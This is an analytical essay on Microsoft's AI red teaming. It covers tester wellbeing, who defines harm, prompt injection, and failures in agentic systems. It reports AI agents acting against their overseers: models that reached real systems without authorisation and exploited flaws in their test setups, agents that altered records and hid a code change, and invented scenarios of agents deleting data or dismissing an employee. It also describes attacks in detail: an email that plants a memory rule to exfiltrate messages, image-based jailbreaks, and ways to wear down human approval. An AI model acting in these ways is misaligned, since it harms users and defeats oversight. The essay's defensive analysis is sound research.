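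Mistreating a machine can distress someone who knows it is a machine. Pendse and colleagues point to a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The participants showed signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. The stress was weaker, but still present, when they could communicate with her only by text, which is closer to testing a chatbot.

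That experiment measured stress at the time, not lasting harm. Pendse and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 content moderators in which 93% had moderate to severe distress, but moderators may look at thousands of graphic images a day, so the figure may not apply to red teamers. Some red teamers whom the AI company Anthropic recruited felt positive about their tasks. The risk is real enough to plan for, but nobody seems to know how many red teamers it affects, and Gillespie and colleagues say there has been little research.

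Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that testers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing content, and write that red teams need procedures for stepping away and resources for mental health. They say their own team uses and contributes to research on wellbeing. The people they thank for feedback include Jina Suh of Microsoft Research, who worked on both of the critical papers.

They give no figures on how many testers use this support or whether it helps, and even figures on use could mislead. The organizers of one public red-teaming event took it as a good sign that nobody had used the on-call therapists. Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may stay away because of stigma or because they don't realize they need help. Employees may also worry about their jobs.

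Automation could spare testers some of the worst material, but Gillespie and colleagues fear that it would make the remaining human work less visible and divert money from supporting the people who do it. Automation is also least suited to the judgments that Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to make, such as how a distressed user would feel.

### Whose values decide

Gillespie and colleagues also ask whose values determine what counts as harm. They compare AI companies with early social media platforms, which relied on their own engineers and other employees to judge which posts were harmful. Those employees often underestimated the harm to women, racial minorities and people with stigmatized sexual identities. This history supports Minnich's call for a wider range of testers.

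Bullwinkel and colleagues encourage testers to ask whether a model's output makes them uncomfortable, much as early moderators worked by the rule "Feel bad? Take it down". Discomfort is a good reason to look more closely, but it is a poor final test. A tester may be embarrassed by a frank answer about sex that helps the person who asked, and may feel no discomfort when a model calmly recommends the wrong dose of a drug.

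Experts can also bring narrow assumptions. Lutz and Weyl (2026), in *Red teaming with faith leaders*, argue that relying on mental-health professionals may suit only some cultures, because most of the world's people turn to other kinds of community support in a crisis. They ran a computational audit and held a workshop in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders tested ChatGPT-5. The leaders identified harms to communities as well as to individuals.

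Such harms would be hard to assess under Microsoft's draft guidelines, because those record the impact on the user. Suppose a chatbot persuades a grieving woman to stop going to her mosque. She might feel better but lose touch with the people who had been supporting her. A psychologist and an imam could reasonably disagree about whether the chatbot had done any harm. The workshop was small and its participants all came from Abrahamic religions, but it does show that someone without a clinical qualification can be an expert.

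In July 2026 Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance. The company's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that many of the riskiest failures require expertise that "no single internal team can fully replicate on its own". Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can take part in its tests. It thanks Minnich, among others, for her work on the project.

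The gifts come with no required results, which gives the labs some independence. They may also be small. Pistorius (2026) reports in *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* that the University of Washington received $25,000. If every lab got the same amount, the total would be $450,000.

Outside researchers can publish criticism that a confidentiality agreement might prevent an employee from sharing. But Gillespie and colleagues point out that outsiders still have to negotiate access to models, and that companies decide whether to act on the findings. The red team doesn't make that decision either. If the psychologist and the imam both joined the team, Microsoft would learn that they disagreed, but a product team would still have to decide what the chatbot should say to the woman.

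## How generative AI enlarges old security risks and adds new ones

People agree more readily about security flaws than about bias, since hardly anyone thinks a stranger should be able to read a company's private files. In the Lessons paper, Bullwinkel and colleagues claim that large language models amplify existing security risks and introduce new ones. Their evidence is stronger for the second claim than for the first.

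### Old flaws in AI products

The testers' main example of an old risk is an application that used generative AI to process video. It relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video and audio. They found that a specially made video file could get the server to send requests to other machines on its internal network, a flaw known as server-side request forgery. An attacker who couldn't contact those machines directly might have used the flaw to reach internal resources and gain higher privileges.

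The product team updated FFmpeg, which fixed the known vulnerability. They also moved it into an isolated environment with no network access, which limits the damage if someone finds another vulnerability.

The AI model played no part in this flaw. A video site without AI would have had it too if it ran the same version of FFmpeg. The case is a good reason to test the whole product, since a team that tested only the model would have missed the problem, but it is not evidence that AI increased the risk.

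The paper's other example is an attack on encrypted chatbot replies. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word, as the model produces them. Encryption hides the letters but not necessarily the length of each token. Someone watching the traffic might see tokens of 3, 6, 3, 1 and 6 letters and guess that the reply begins "You should see a doctor". Bullwinkel and colleagues cite researchers who used these lengths to reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot.

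Again the flaw was outside the model. The fix was to send data more safely, for example by adding filler so that every piece has the same length. Eavesdroppers have long learned things from the size of encrypted messages. They can learn more from chatbot traffic, because chatbots send replies almost word by word and people tell them private things.

AI can also expose mistakes that used to stay hidden. On the 2024 Azure Security Podcast episode, a speaker who was apparently one of the hosts gave the example of a company with poor controls on who can open which files. Employees could always have opened files they shouldn't see, but they had trouble finding them until they had an AI assistant that searches everything.

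### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

The clearest new risk is prompt injection. In Microsoft's video series, Minnich explains it using the example of an assistant that summarizes email. The application gives the model the operator's hidden instructions, the user's request and the emails as a single stream of tokens. The model has no built-in way to separate these parts. Because it was trained to follow instructions, it may follow one that a stranger wrote in an email.

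Conventional software can avoid this because a programmer can tell a database to store whatever a customer types in the name field as data, even if it reads like a command. Since the 1970s, security specialists have advised keeping commands and data apart, as one of the podcast's hosts pointed out, but language models mix them.

In several operations, the red team has used hidden instructions to change a model's behavior and extract private data. New kinds of input give attackers more ways to attack a model. One model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested usually refused text requests to produce illegal content, but often complied when the request came through an image.

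Developers can filter what reaches the model and train it to rank its operator's instructions above other text. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend both defenses but say they can only reduce the risk. They cite a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing a particular output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. Safety training makes harmful outputs less likely but not impossible.

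The result doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find, so some attacks may be impractical. Bullwinkel and colleagues sensibly conclude that defenders should try to make an attack cost more than it is worth. They expect developers to largely contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory error that was a serious problem in the early 2000s.

That comparison may be optimistic. Programmers can prevent most buffer overflows by using languages that check memory automatically, but they have no equally dependable way to make a model treat text only as data. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (June 2026) still describes injection through outside content as the red team's most reliable way into a system.

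Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model reading untrusted text may output anything, including any private information in its input. An email assistant built on that assumption could still summarize a stranger's message but couldn't send anything without a separate check.

### What changes when a model can act

Prompt injection becomes more dangerous in an AI agent, a system built on a language model that can use tools and take actions for a user. In early 2024 Minnich said that the combination of reading data and taking actions really concerned her. Another speaker, probably Bryan, did not expect AI systems to gain much more autonomy in the short term. By April 2025 Minnich was describing a field that was changing every day, in an interview with Howard, Young and colleagues (2025) for the episode *Securing Agentic AI*.

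Minnich explained on the Azure Security Podcast that familiar failures matter more once a system can act. A user can notice when a chatbot invents a fact, but an agent that invents a destination may book a flight to the wrong part of the world. Someone who jailbreaks an agent controls what it does as well as what it says.

Minnich also said that the chance of fabrications and bad behavior rises as developers connect more models. Suppose ten models work in sequence and each gets its step right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent and no model corrects another, the chain succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Having models check each other's work can raise that rate, and Minnich recommends using AI models as monitors. But the rate can fall further if an attacker takes over one agent and uses it to manipulate the others.

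Agents are better evidence than the video application that AI enlarges old risks. OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, launched in January 2026 and spread quickly. According to Microsoft, an early security audit found 512 vulnerabilities, and within a week more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking passwords or other credentials. Leaked credentials are an old problem, but these belonged to software that people had connected to their own accounts and tools. OpenClaw's marketplace also contained 336 malicious plugins. Malicious plugins are old too, but Microsoft warns that an agent's plugin can do harm through plain-language instructions, with no malicious code for a scanner to find.

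### The email agent with a corrupted memory

Minnich's team built an email agent to show how one bad message could have a lasting effect. She described the test on the podcast, and *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2025 whitepaper she co-wrote with Bryan, Severi and others, gives the results. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide what to do with each incoming email. It also kept a memory and decided for itself what to store there.

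The testers sent an email that planted a false rule in the agent's memory to forward certain messages to an outside address. Later emails from innocent senders triggered the forwarding. In the whitepaper's version, the rule covered messages about the company's internal code, and the attack worked 40% of the time. It failed when the agent replied without checking its memory. The success rate rose to over 80% when the testers told the agent to check its memory before replying.

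An instruction that would normally make an assistant more useful therefore made this attack about twice as effective. The rates are imprecise, since four successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from about 17% to 69%. But a single success is enough to leak a message, and the agent kept handling unrelated emails correctly, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Bryan and colleagues suggest requiring outside approval before an agent stores a memory, and checking each memory before the agent acts on it.

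### The car-dealership chatbot

When a podcast host asked for an example of a real-world attack, Minnich described one from late 2023 on a car dealership's chatbot. She said the chatbot could close sales, and someone had used a simple jailbreak to get a $70,000 car for a dollar. In the video series, also from 2025, she said the chatbot wasn't connected to a payment system and the dealership lost no money. She said the dealership was in Quebec.

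News reports support the second account, apart from the location. Landymore reports in *Car Dealership Disturbed When Its AI Is Caught Offering Chevys for $1* that the dealership was Chevy of Watsonville in California and that its chatbot handled online inquiries. The chatbot wrongly called its offer legally binding. The Autopian's *Chevy Dealer's AI Chatbot Allegedly Recommended Fords, Gave Free Access To ChatGPT* describes a link to dealership systems, but the link was meant to give customers specific information. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that the dealership honored none of the chatbot's offers.

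Minnich used the incident on the podcast as an example of a hijacked agent, but it is a better example of prompt injection, since nobody actually got a car for one dollar. A chatbot's words can still cost a company money, though. CSO's *AI red teaming comes of age* (2026) recalls that Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy for bereaved travelers. A customer relied on it, and the airline had to answer in court for what its chatbot had said, even though no one had attacked the system.

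### Minnich's advice on agents

Minnich begins with ordinary security, advising companies to control who can instruct an agent and what it can access, run it in an isolated environment, and keep an audit trail. For the newer risks, she recommends filtering prompts, checking the agent's memory for tampering, and adding "circuit breakers" that halt an agent when it behaves unusually. She also wants people to review high-impact actions, although she concedes that human reviewers can't keep up with automated systems.

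She also said that agents are not for "super high-risk situations", and named medicine and national security. She acknowledged that people may try to use them there anyway, and urged them to do so slowly and without relying on them too much. Her caution makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse. A hospital agent that drafts a letter for a doctor to check is much less dangerous than one that changes a prescription.

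In its June 2026 update, Microsoft says that bypassing human approval was the failure its testers exploited most consistently in a year of attacking agents. The testers wore people down with repeated requests or split a harmful task into steps that each looked harmless. Several attacks needed no human action once the agent was running.

Microsoft gives no success rates, and its testers were trying to defeat these controls, so approval may work better in everyday use. But approval offers little protection if the person doesn't know what they are approving. Microsoft now recommends basing the approval message on what the agent's tools are about to do, rather than on the agent's description, and reviewing hard-to-undo actions more strictly.

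Limits on access are more dependable because they don't require anyone to notice a problem. They work whether an attacker has hijacked the agent or the agent has made a mistake. But someone has to set them up correctly, and in 2026 even a leading AI company failed to do so.

### Failures without an attacker

In July 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

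Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes the company's response. Anthropic used automated monitors to check transcripts of its recent internal evaluations for similar problems. In tests run inside its own isolated environments, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. Some models had exploited mistakes in the setup of those environments but had not compromised any outside system.

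These events support Minnich's advice on isolation. Anthropic has also adopted software similar to her circuit breakers. It detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

It is harder to say which of the red team's two categories these incidents belong to. The 2025 taxonomy divides failures into security and safety, and safety corresponds roughly to responsible-AI harm. Several of its invented scenarios involve no attacker:

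| Failure | Category | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive agency | Security | A manager asks for advice about a struggling employee, and the agent dismisses the employee |
| Misinterpretation of instructions | Safety | A user wants to delete one record, and the agent deletes the whole table |
| Too little information for consent | Safety | A user approves an email without seeing its contents or recipients, and a sensitive document reaches the wrong people |
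| Putting the goal before safety | Safety | A database is nearly full, so the agent deletes all the old entries to make room for new ones |

The kind of damage doesn't determine whether a failure is labeled security or safety. The dismissal harms a person but counts as a security failure, while the lost data and the leaked document count as safety failures.

Anthropic's incidents are even harder to classify. Bryan and colleagues define a security failure as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the agent's own system, but Claude affected systems belonging to other people. The closest match is insufficient isolation, a security failure in which an agent reaches systems outside its intended scope. That category describes the mistaken internet connection, but it doesn't distinguish a model that mistook the real systems for part of the test from one that knew they were real.

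The taxonomy lists misalignment, in which an agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator doesn't want, as an effect of other failures. Anthropic studies it as a problem in its own right, with case studies of agents altering records and hiding a code change. Testers who treat misalignment as a possible cause of failures will run different tests. They might, for instance, give an agent an ordinary task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, and see whether it stops.

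Microsoft's statements in 2026 suggest that its team is moving in this direction. Bryan told CSO that agents combine the risks of traditional software with the security and safety risks of AI, and that the company's conventional red team and its AI Red Team, though still separate, increasingly work together. When Microsoft announced its alliance with outside researchers in July, it included "alignment failures" in its description of what AI red teaming now involves. Fast Company's *This Microsoft security team stress-tests AI for its worst-case scenarios* says that the team also explores situations where AI evades human oversight.

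The taxonomy has been slower to change. Of the seven kinds of failure that Microsoft added in June 2026, six involve an attacker or a compromised component. The seventh is an agent revealing details of its own design. This can happen when an ordinary user asks, but Microsoft mainly worries that the details help attackers. None of the seven covers an agent that works around a restriction when nobody is attacking it.
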